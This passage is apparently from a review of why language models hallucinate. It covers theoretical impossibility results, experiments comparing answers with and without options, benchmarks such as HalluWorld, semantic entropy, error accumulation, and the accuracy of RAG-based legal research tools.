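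Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models of some class, at every stage of training, and list all the inputs. Then define f so that it contradicts the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

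| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, f | no | no | yes |

Every model is wrong at least once, however long the two lists are. In a stronger version of the proof, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, and another theorem applies to any single computable model.

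The basic argument needs only two possible answers, so it doesn't depend on an open output space. Xu and colleagues also prove that, even if a model only has to say whether one item comes before another in an ordering, for every model there is an ordering it gets wrong. The same reasoning would apply to a classifier with two labels.

The key assumption is that f may depend on the models. For each class of models, there is some possible truth that they get wrong, but it need not be the actual truth. Ana Duarte's birthday, for example, does not depend on what any model outputs. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes twice as long for each extra letter. But recalling a birthday takes very little computation,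 and they acknowledge that their result does not cover errors on problems a model is computationally able to solve.

The paper also describes two ways around the result. The theorem about single models does not apply to a model that consults a database, because the model then has information about f beyond its training examples. A model that never answers also avoids hallucination, but one that answers even one unseen question will be wrong in some formal world.

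### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result and prove a slightly stronger version. But they object that the number of inputs on which a model fails does not determine how often it fails. Suppose that people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its error rate is about one in a million.

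Enough training data can provably bring the probability of error as close to zero as anyone wants, whatever the truth is and however often people ask each question. The proof uses a simple program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty text for any other question. The proof assumes that the training answers are all correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as later questions. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires a limit on how often long questions occur.

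The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible texts of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no other method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Below a certain amount of data, for every method there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which it is wrong at least half the time on average. They don't conclude that practical models need this much data, because real language has structure that a model can use.

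Rote Memorizer is an exact store with a reliable "not found" signal. Suzuki and colleagues count its empty texts as hallucinations unless an empty text is acceptable, but it never states a falsehood if its training data is correct. More data therefore increases its coverage but not its truthfulness. The proof counters the argument from infinitely many questions, but the system it uses is closer to a database than to a language model.

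Suzuki and colleagues admit that whether a small error probability is acceptable depends on the use. They compare such errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept codes that fail on very rare inputs.

### A future that differs from the past

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, by Bowen Xu, agrees that errors can become rare if the questions people ask resemble the training data. The paper argues that an intelligent system cannot count on that resemblance, because it has to work in an open world, where space, time and tasks are unbounded and past patterns may stop holding. This assumption differs from the open-world assumption about missing records.

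Bowen Xu also rejects the diagonal argument. Xu argues that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and in theory enough training data could cover them all. Xu also finds it unrealistic for the truth to depend on the model, as if a tester taught a model that 1 + 1 is 3 and then insisted that the answer was 4.

Bowen Xu's own argument is that any learner has to generalise from finite experience to new cases, and nothing in that experience guarantees which generalisation is right. The classic illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. Bowen Xu regards errors about facts in the training data as correctable and errors of generalisation as inevitable, and does not count outdated facts, such as the claim that China's capital is Chang'an, as hallucinations.

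This argument does not depend on the size of the output space either, since the turkey only has to predict whether it will get food. The turkey's mistake is also not a fabrication, because its experience supported the prediction. A wrong birthday for Duarte is a different kind of error, because her birthday will never change and no pattern in other people's birthdays points to 3 August. Bowen Xu's argument therefore explains reasonable predictions that turn out to be false, but it is less useful for explaining invented dates and references.

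A system could avoid errors of generalisation by answering "I don't know" to everything it has not seen. Bowen Xu accepts this answer for problems that nobody can solve but rejects it as a general policy. If a system has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, people would expect it to work out 1 × 2. A program that only looks up stored answers couldn't do this, but an expert system could, because the answer follows from the fact and the rule. The example shows that a useful system must go beyond its records, but it doesn't show that doing so must risk an error. The risk arises when the system must answer questions that its facts and rules don't settle.

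Bowen Xu adds that a second model trained to filter out false answers would not solve the problem, because that model would also have to generalise to new cases.

### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give the most direct answer to whether an infinite output space forces a system to state falsehoods. They define a language as any infinite set of strings and set up a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite but must be countable, meaning each language has a numbered position. The adversary secretly picks a target language, K, from the list and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, eventually including all of them. After each one, the generator must produce a string the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells it whether that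 string belongs to K. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it produces is in K.

Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the adversary has shown 12 and 18. The target must then be the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 or of 6.

| Next output | Multiples of 1 | Multiples of 2 | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 6 |
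|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| 8 | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| 9 | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |

Every multiple of 6 is safe because it belongs to all four candidates. Outputting 8 would be a guess even if the target is the even numbers, because the data do not yet rule out the multiples of 3 or 6. The 8 would be valid by luck, like a model's unsupported answer of 14 May for Duarte.

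A cautious generator would produce only multiples of 6. If the target is the even numbers, it would leave out two-thirds of them. This is the conflict between validity (producing nothing false) and breadth (covering everything that is true). In this example the conflict is temporary. If the adversary next shows 20, only the multiples of 1 and 2 remain, and 8 becomes safe. The greatest common divisor of the data can fall only finitely many times before it reaches the true value, so the cautious generator eventually covers the whole target, although the data never confirm that it has.

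In some collections, no new string belongs to every language that fits the data, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more general method. At step t, the generator looks at the first t languages on the list and keeps those that contain all the data. A remaining language is critical if it is contained in every remaining language before it on the list. The generator then produces a new string from the last critical language.

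At step 2, after seeing 12 and 18, the generator has considered only the multiples of 1 and of 2, so it might produce 2, which is an error if the target is the multiples of 6. If all the data up to step 6 are multiples of 6, the multiples of 1, 2 and 6 are critical by then. The multiples of 3 are not critical, because some are odd. The generator now produces multiples of 6.

This works for every countable list. If an earlier language on the list does not contain all of K, the adversary must eventually show a string of K that the language lacks, which rules it out. Once all such languages are ruled out, K is critical, and every critical language after it on the list is a subset of K. Once the generator looks far enough down the list, it produces only valid strings. By contrast, Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that correctly naming the target is impossible for many collections.

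An infinite output space therefore does not make falsehood inevitable. But the guarantee is much weaker than a database query's, because the generator can make any finite number of errors, with no sign of when they have stopped. The generator also chooses which string to produce, while the models of Xu and colleagues must answer every question. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) explains that if the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for the generator to avoid further errors, whichever language is the target.

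### When validity and breadth conflict permanently

Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. If the smallest number the adversary has shown so far is −3, −4 is a guess, since the target may start at −3. However many numbers the adversary shows, there is always a smallest one, so the data never prove that the target is all the integers. Naming the target in the limit is impossible for this collection.

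In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that the conflict is permanent for such collections. They assume that training examples are drawn at random from K. A generator is valid if everything it can produce is an unseen string of K, and it has breadth if it can produce every unseen string of K. If a collection's target cannot be identified in the limit, no generator in a broad class achieves both, however much data it has. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, even if it can call other programs. Allowing a generator to miss finitely many strings doesn't help if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. They report that later papers proved the main result without restricting the class of generator.

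The theorem shows that, for these collections, a generator must give up either validity or full breadth. As Kalavasis and colleagues point out, a model that only ever writes "I am a language model" makes no errors, so the theorem does not show that language models must fabricate. They also show that a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable collection if the training data include strings labelled as invalid. Such labels resemble the corrections that models receive in post-training.

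### How much breadth a valid generator can have

This definition of breadth is strict because the generator must be able to produce every missing string at once. A weaker definition counts the strings it produces over time. With the integers, each time the adversary shows a new smallest number, the generator could guess a few numbers below it, then stop until the adversary shows another. If the target has a smallest member, the adversary can show a new smallest number only finitely many times, so the generator makes finitely many errors. If the target is all the integers, every guess is valid.

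Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, summarise what is possible under this definition. They rank the strings of K, for example by importance, and measure the share of the first n strings that the generator produces as n grows. For every countable collection, a generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee a share of one half. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can produce about half of the strings before the generator does.

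A generator can cover half of a language overall and still neglect one region of it, such as a particular topic, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure the share it covers within every sufficiently large region. They give an exact formula for the best guarantee for each target when the strings lie along a line. Depending on the collection, this guarantee can be anything from zero to one half, and a single generator achieves the best value for every target. When the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as they do when a model represents texts as points, a generator that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another.

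Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) add deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, so that the string ranked i in the target language counts only if the generator produces it by step D(i). They construct a collection of languages for which any generator that eventually stops making errors can end up producing a zero share of the target on time, whatever the deadlines are. In the proof, an adversary shows strings from a small language for a long time before revealing that the target is larger. A generator that avoids errors has to stay within the small language until then, so it misses the deadlines for most of the target.

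Allowing occasional errors solves this problem. If D(i) grows faster than linearly, a generator can reach a timely share of one half while its share of false outputs falls towards zero. That false share must not fall too quickly. With D(i) = i², it must fall more slowly than 1/√t, which is 0.1% after a million steps. If D(i) grows only linearly, a timely share of zero is again unavoidable for some collections, even with an error rate that falls towards zero. The results of Ganju and colleagues are the closest of these to an argument that useful generation requires some false statements, but they depend on an adversary who chooses the order of the examples.

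### Languages and sets of true statements

Kalavasis and colleagues suggest reading K as the facts of the world, so that anything outside it is a hallucination. If K includes arithmetic, validity alone is easy, because a program can print infinitely many true sums without learning anything. Validity becomes difficult when someone else chooses the question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, but the basic version requires every candidate language to contain arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. "Ana Duarte was born on" doesn't meet that requirement, because it has only one correct date. They also cover such prompts, but the generator then needs to be able to answer harder questions about the candidate languages.

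Some other assumptions are also more favourable than real conditions. Every example is true, while real training text contains falsehoods. The target never changes, so a fact such as the name of a capital city cannot become outdated. The generator is not allowed to repeat what it has seen, although people who ask for a birthday usually want a fact somebody has already recorded. It also cannot decline to produce a string.

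For arbitrary facts, the most important assumption is that the list of candidates is countable. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption and studies the long-run share of steps on which the generator makes an error. For any countable collection, a generator can succeed with only finitely many errors, so the long-run rate is zero. But for every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is an uncountable collection for which that rate is the lowest a generator can achieve. For some collections, the adversary can prevent a given generator from producing even one correct string.

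A simple example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose there are infinitely many people, each with an ID number that can be any whole number, and a statement is true if it pairs a person with the right number. The adversary goes through the people in order and gives each a number that the generator has not yet guessed for that person. Every new statement the generator makes is then false. If the generator follows fixed rules, the adversary can work out all the numbers in advance, so the truth does not have to change during the game.

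There are uncountably many ways to assign these numbers. If the adversary could use only assignments that some computer program can produce, there would be countably many. By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, a generator with unlimited computing power would then make only finitely many errors, even though the output space would be the same.

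## Experiments that vary the answer format or the world

The theorems so far concern idealised systems, but researchers can test a real language model by asking it the same question with and without a list of options. The model is wrong more often without the list, as we would expect if an open output space causes fabrication. However, removing the options also changes how much help the model gets, how clear the question is and how people grade the answer.

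### The same questions with and without options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, removed the options from two sets of exam-style questions. A second model compared each free answer with the correct one, and agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. Many questions were too vague without their options or had several right answers. Two people filtered these out, leaving 493 questions from a sample of MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, which covers advanced science. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% without options, and the best model scored 60%.

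Later studies also found large gaps. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used 2,576 medical exam questions, and *ROUNDS* (2026) used five sets of diagnosis questions. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used calculations about the atmosphere. When the models in that study weren't given answer options, they had to write a program that computed the answer. For the figure below, any result within 20% of the right answer counts as correct.

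| Questions and models | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, average of 12 models | 82.3% | 50.9% |
| Diagnoses, average of 7 models | 76.9% | 57.0% |
| Atmospheric calculations, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% |

The medical exam gap is partly due to incomplete questions, which Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter out. For example, one question is only to identify "the true statement" about a particular tooth, which nobody could do reliably without seeing the statements.

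These figures also measure accuracy rather than fabrication. When no options are given, some of the lost points may come from refusals, whereas picking a wrong option always counts as a specific false claim. The gap in fabrication could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap in accuracy.

### Guessing, clues and recognition

Some of the advantage of multiple choice is luck. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so

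k = (s − ¼) / (1 − ¼)

For the medical exams, a score of 82.3% gives k = 76.4%, so blind guessing explains about 6 of the 31 points. After Ran and colleagues applied the same correction to six models, the gap was still 20 to 39 points. It shrank to between 12 and 27 points when they removed questions with faulty answer keys. Having to write a program makes the task harder for weak models, but on another set of problems the stronger models did about as well with a program as with prose.

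A model can also use the options to detect its mistakes. Ran and colleagues found that models often calculated the same wrong value in both formats, but when given options, they then chose the nearest one. Chandak and colleagues saw models work through a problem, then try again when their result was not among the options.

Clues in the wording of the options can also help a model. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, but only 23% without this training. This shows that the options contain clues, but not how much a model relies on them when it can also read the question. Some uses of the options are also more than superficial. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning when they saw only the options, and found that they also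 recalled facts, spotted inaccurate options and inferred the likely question.

A further part of the gap arises because models can recognize answers that they know but fail to recall. A model may have learned that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the club when asked where the band first played. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that follow the order of a fact in its source text with questions that reverse it. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. When answer options were provided, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models tested. A partial hint can also help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying the first token of the answer raised the accuracy of Gemma-3 12B from 39.7% to 55.9%. This overstates the effect on recall, because some answers are only one token long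 and the hint reveals them in full.

### Changing the number of options

To isolate the effect of the output space, an experiment would have to change the number of permitted answers without giving the model more or less help. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) come close in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took groups of five questions about the same passage, each with four options, pooled the options into one list of 20, and had the model match each question with an answer. Accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest of 11 models and by 24 points for the weakest.

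A second test used the same questions and a list of the same length, but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every model did at least as well as it had with four options. So a longer list lowered accuracy only when the extra options were plausible. This agrees with the theoretical result that adding possible answers matters little if a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. But choosing from 20 listed options is still very different from open-ended generation.

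Chandak and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the output is more restricted but the model cannot compare options. They showed a 7-billion-parameter model hard mathematics problems with one proposed answer at a time and asked whether that answer was correct. The model got credit for a problem only if it accepted the right answer and rejected all the others. It succeeded on about 50% of problems, compared with about 52% when it wrote its own answers. Restricting replies to "true" or "false" therefore gave no advantage, although this test was stricter because each problem required several correct judgements.

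In another version, the model saw only the problem, and software chose the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. This restricted the output without showing the model the options. The results were almost unrelated to which problems the model could solve in free text. However, this method also prevented the model from writing out its working, so it does not isolate the effect of restricting the output space either.

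Models can still give baseless answers when they choose from a short list. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to some questions and allowed the reply "none". Seven of eight models with public parameters still gave an answer other than "none" to at least 87% of those questions.

### A world that researchers fully specify

A model's answers to exam questions depend on what it learned in training, which researchers usually cannot inspect. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) instead built small worlds in which a program records every fact. They applied their earlier definition of hallucination as error relative to a reference world, and controlled which part of that world the model was given.

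The benchmark has 839 questions about rooms on a grid, 350 about chess positions and 529 about records of software work on a Linux computer. Perception questions ask about something in the current view, such as whether a red ball is visible. Memory questions require the model to combine earlier observations, and causal questions ask what an action would lead to. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that the evidence is insufficient. The next table gives error rates for four of the 13 models tested on the grid worlds. The overall rate includes questions that combine several skills.

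| Model | Perception | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 28.1% |

The strongest models answer nearly all perception questions correctly because the answer is in the text they are given. For a memory question, the model has to update what it has read. In one level, a river carries objects along at a fixed speed while a notice board still lists their starting positions. Models tended to repeat the notice instead of calculating how far the objects had moved.

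Causal questions require the model to simulate future events. In another level, water advances one row at a time, and the model has to predict which squares will still be passable. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors there, but OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time. Written rules can also distract a model. In a level about a chain of locks and gates, Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% with one that stated the rules accurately.

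Writing out intermediate steps can greatly reduce errors. In chess, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48.3% of questions without reasoning and on 0.3% with it. Most of these questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would produce an error rate near 50%. When the model had to count captured pieces from a list of moves, without seeing the board, reasoning cut its error rate from 85.4% to zero. But on the causal grid questions, reasoning raised the error rate of Opus 4.6 from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate states.

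The uncertainty questions come closest to testing for fabrication, because a model can fail them by giving a definite answer that its evidence does not support. GPT-5.5 almost never failed them in the grid worlds, but it failed 23.1% of them on the Linux records, which were up to 60,000 characters long. Its error rate on every other type of question about those records was below 3%. Many of the other errors in the benchmark are not fabrications. For example, a model that copies an outdated notice is repeating a source.

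HalluWorld shows that models give false answers even when both the world and the expected answers are closed. Its questions required a yes or no, a number, a position or another short answer in a fixed format. The program that marks the answers has the same short list of possible replies, but it computes the right one from the full state of the world. Nobody asked the same models to describe the same rooms in their own words, so the results don't show how many errors an open format would add.

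### Splitting a long answer into claims

A program can grade an answer like "red" or "6" by comparing it with the correct answer. It can't grade a biography of Ana Duarte this way, because many different biographies could be accurate and each fact could be worded in many ways. The biography also makes many claims, some of which may be true and others false.

The usual solution is to split the text into separate claims and check each one against a source. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports a company's revenue as $2.1 billion, below analysts' expectations. A summary states that the company "exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion" and that its chief executive praised its strong performance. If the evaluator treats the revenue and the comparison with expectations as separate claims, one of the three claims is true and the summary scores 33%. If the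 evaluator treats them as one claim, neither of the two claims is true and the same summary scores zero.

Evaluators must also keep any expression of doubt when they split an answer. If they drop "probably" from "Duarte was probably born in May", they may record a confident error that the model did not make. Splitting an answer, even carefully, does not reveal what it omits.

Long answers are hard to compare with multiple-choice answers because the long format changes the number of claims, the choice of what to mention and the method of grading, along with the output space.

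### Semantic entropy

Researchers can also look for signs of fabrication without a source, by asking a model the same question several times. Simply counting different answers would not work, because "14 May" and "the fourteenth of May" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method, software collects K answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, then

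H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model gives Duarte's birthday ten times. If five answers mean 14 May, three mean 3 August and two mean 9 June, H is 1.03. If all ten mean the same date, H is 0. The 365-label classifier's answers would need no grouping, because each date has only one label.

According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that high semantic entropy can reveal some hallucinations, even on questions unlike those used to develop a detector. Later researchers estimated semantic entropy from a model's internal signals to avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling.

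The method detects only inconsistency, so a model that answers "3 August" all ten times has an entropy of 0 even if the date is wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that such consistently confident errors are still hard to identify. A small sample may also miss some of the answers a model could give. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.595 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of hallucinations from correct answers. A detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.825.

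### Do errors accumulate?

Suppose an answer contains 50 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

although the average answer contains only one false claim. To be wholly correct 95% of the time, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.9% per claim.

A model's errors on separate questions are sometimes close to independent. In the pooling experiment, one model answered 70% of questions correctly in groups of three and 64% in groups of six. If its errors were independent, it would have answered every question correctly in 34% of the groups of three and 7% of the groups of six. It actually did so in 35% and 9%.

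Claims in a text are different because later ones often build on earlier ones. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) collected 600 answers to short factual questions from three models, and 128 of them stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim based on it. That alone does not prove that the first error caused the later ones, since a model may know little about the subject. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested for a causal effect by altering what a model had already written. Adding errors made later claims less accurate, and correcting errors made them more accurate, but by a smaller amount. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also reports a causal effect and finds it stronger in larger models.

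Such dependence can change how many false claims the flawed answers contain without changing the 36%. The chance that every claim is true is the product of each claim's chance of being true given that all the earlier ones are. If each of those chances is 98%, the product is 36%, whatever happens after the first error. But if accuracy drops to 80% for every claim after the first error, the average number of false claims per answer rises from 1 to about 4.3. Average accuracy is then 91.4%, and someone who assumed independence would calculate from that figure that only 1% of answers are wholly correct.

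Accuracy can also decline for reasons other than earlier errors. When the experimenters held the share of correct earlier claims fixed, longer answers still became less accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes two possible reasons besides error propagation. A model may find it harder to keep track of a long text, or it may state its most reliable facts first and then run out of them. Either would push the accuracy of later claims below 98% and so reduce the share of wholly correct answers.

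Self-correction has the opposite effect. If a model found and fixed half of its errors before answering, each claim would have a 99% chance of being correct, and 61% of 50-claim answers would be wholly correct. Models sometimes recover from errors, but *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that a single correction is often not enough. Its measure of whether a line of reasoning has gone wrong rises quickly after an error and falls only after sustained correction.

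## What answering from retrieved documents restores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model before it answers. The results can supply facts that the model never learned or had no room to store, but the model can still write anything. RAG reduces false answers, though by less than vendors have promised. This reduction shows that the freedom to write anything is not the only cause of fabrication.

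### From question to cited answer

Suppose an archive has scanned its registers and local newspapers, and someone asks its chatbot when Ana Duarte was born. Software has already cut the documents into short passages. In many systems, it has also converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then computes an embedding for the question and selects the passages with the closest embeddings, say five. Other systems rank passages by the words they share with the question.

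The software puts the five passages and the question in the model's context, the text the model receives as input. It usually adds an instruction to answer only from the passages and to cite them by number. The model then writes an answer, such as "Ana Duarte was born on 14 May 1931 [2]".

The archive stores documents exactly and outside the model, so the limits on what the model's parameters can hold no longer apply to the facts in those documents. But most of the steps in answering from them offer weaker guarantees than a database query.

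| Step | Database query | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Names the exact field and condition | Ordinary language, which may be ambiguous |
| Search | Returns every matching row and no others | Returns the passages that seem most similar |
| Source | A value in a field, possibly wrong | Free text, possibly wrong, outdated or about someone else |
| Answer | Copies or calculates from stored values | New text, which may misreport the source or add to it |
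| No match | Empty result | The closest passages, unless designers set a minimum similarity |

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports examples of most of these failures in commercial legal research tools. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Another answer described a legal standard for abortion cases that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but described the old standard.

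When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther. A database of judges would have returned an empty result. The search step returns the closest passage even when none is relevant, just as a classifier without an "unknown" label picks a label even when none fits.

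### Three steps at 95%

Suppose the search finds the right document for 95% of questions, the passage taken from it contains the answer 95% of the time, and the model reports that answer correctly 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. This is doubtful in practice, because a question about an obscure person with a common name is probably harder at every step. The system would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures fell on the same questions and 85% of the time if they never coincided, so 86% is close to the worst case. The 86% figure doesn't depend on independence if each 95% counts only the questions on which the earlier steps succeeded.

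The other 14% of questions could get either a false answer or no answer. In this example, the retrieved passages don't contain the answer to 9.75% of questions. If the model declined to answer all of those, only about 4.5% of questions would get a false answer. If it guessed wrongly every time, about 14% would. So roughly two-thirds of the possible errors depend on how the model handles questions its passages don't answer.

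These figures measure whether an answer matches its source. A model that accurately reports the clerk's "1913" is counted as correct even if the clerk was wrong. If the source were also right only 95% of the time, independently of the other factors, the share of true answers would fall to about 81%.

### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest providers of legal research in the United States, promoted RAG as a cure for hallucination. To test this, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing the tools fail. The questions covered general research, differences between courts or periods, simple facts about cases, and false premises. The researchers tested three tools between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. A separate grader agreed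 with 85% of the ratings in a sample of 48.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers misread sources and outdated law as well as fabrication. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on a third. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately, mainly because it refused to answer or gave no source for 62%.

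Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, so better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. Westlaw's tool often had relevant documents but misread them. In one case it reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided, and in another it presented a defendant's statement as the court's ruling. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more room for error.

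GPT-4 without any search hallucinated more often than all three tools. But the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged guessing. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Sufficient Context*. They gave one small model, Mistral 7B, the same questions with and without retrieved passages. Many of the questions required combining several facts.

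| Question set | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

The model was free to write anything in both conditions, so missing information must have caused some of its errors. On Musique, however, most of the new correct answers replaced refusals, and the rate of wrong answers hardly fell.

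### Legal research tools in 2026

Daniel Ho, who had worked on the 2024 study, later worked with a different team to test newer tools that compare laws across US states (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*). The team used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly.

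The two tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI gave 596 apparently false "yes" answers. For example, it reported that Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, citing provisions about other matters. Lexis+ AI gave 97, but it found only 29% of the laws in the survey. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten their explanations, which may have lowered its score.

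STARA, a research system, scored 83% on the same questions. It attaches definitions and cross-references to each legal provision before a language model judges its relevance. The whole test took days of computing, whereas vendors advertise that the commercial tools can survey all fifty states in minutes. The gap in scores suggests that much of the commercial tools' error came from their design rather than a fixed limit of RAG.

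These results don't show whether commercial tools have improved since 2024, because the products and questions were different. Other tools have done better on other tasks. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions. Alexi, one of the legal tools, scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to its vendor's press release on Business Wire. LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that some tools indicated when they could not find the right documents. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, so a published score may be for a version that customers no longer use.

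### When the passages lack the answer

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The answer does not have to be true, so a passage that gives the clerk's 1913 as Duarte's birth year would be sufficient.

They labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and found that the passages were sufficient to answer 55% of them. They then compared the answers of several 2024 models.

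| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only about 52 questions had insufficient passages, so the differences between models are uncertain. But every model gave some wrong answers even with sufficient passages, and none reliably declined to answer when the passages were insufficient.

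Supplying passages also made models less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining 100% of questions to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suspect that any related text, even text that lacks the answer, makes a model more confident.

On larger question sets, models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information to answer them. Many of these answers probably came from training, and some yes-or-no questions could be answered correctly by chance. The answers are true but don't follow from the passages, so a system designed for source-relative correctness should not present them as if they did.

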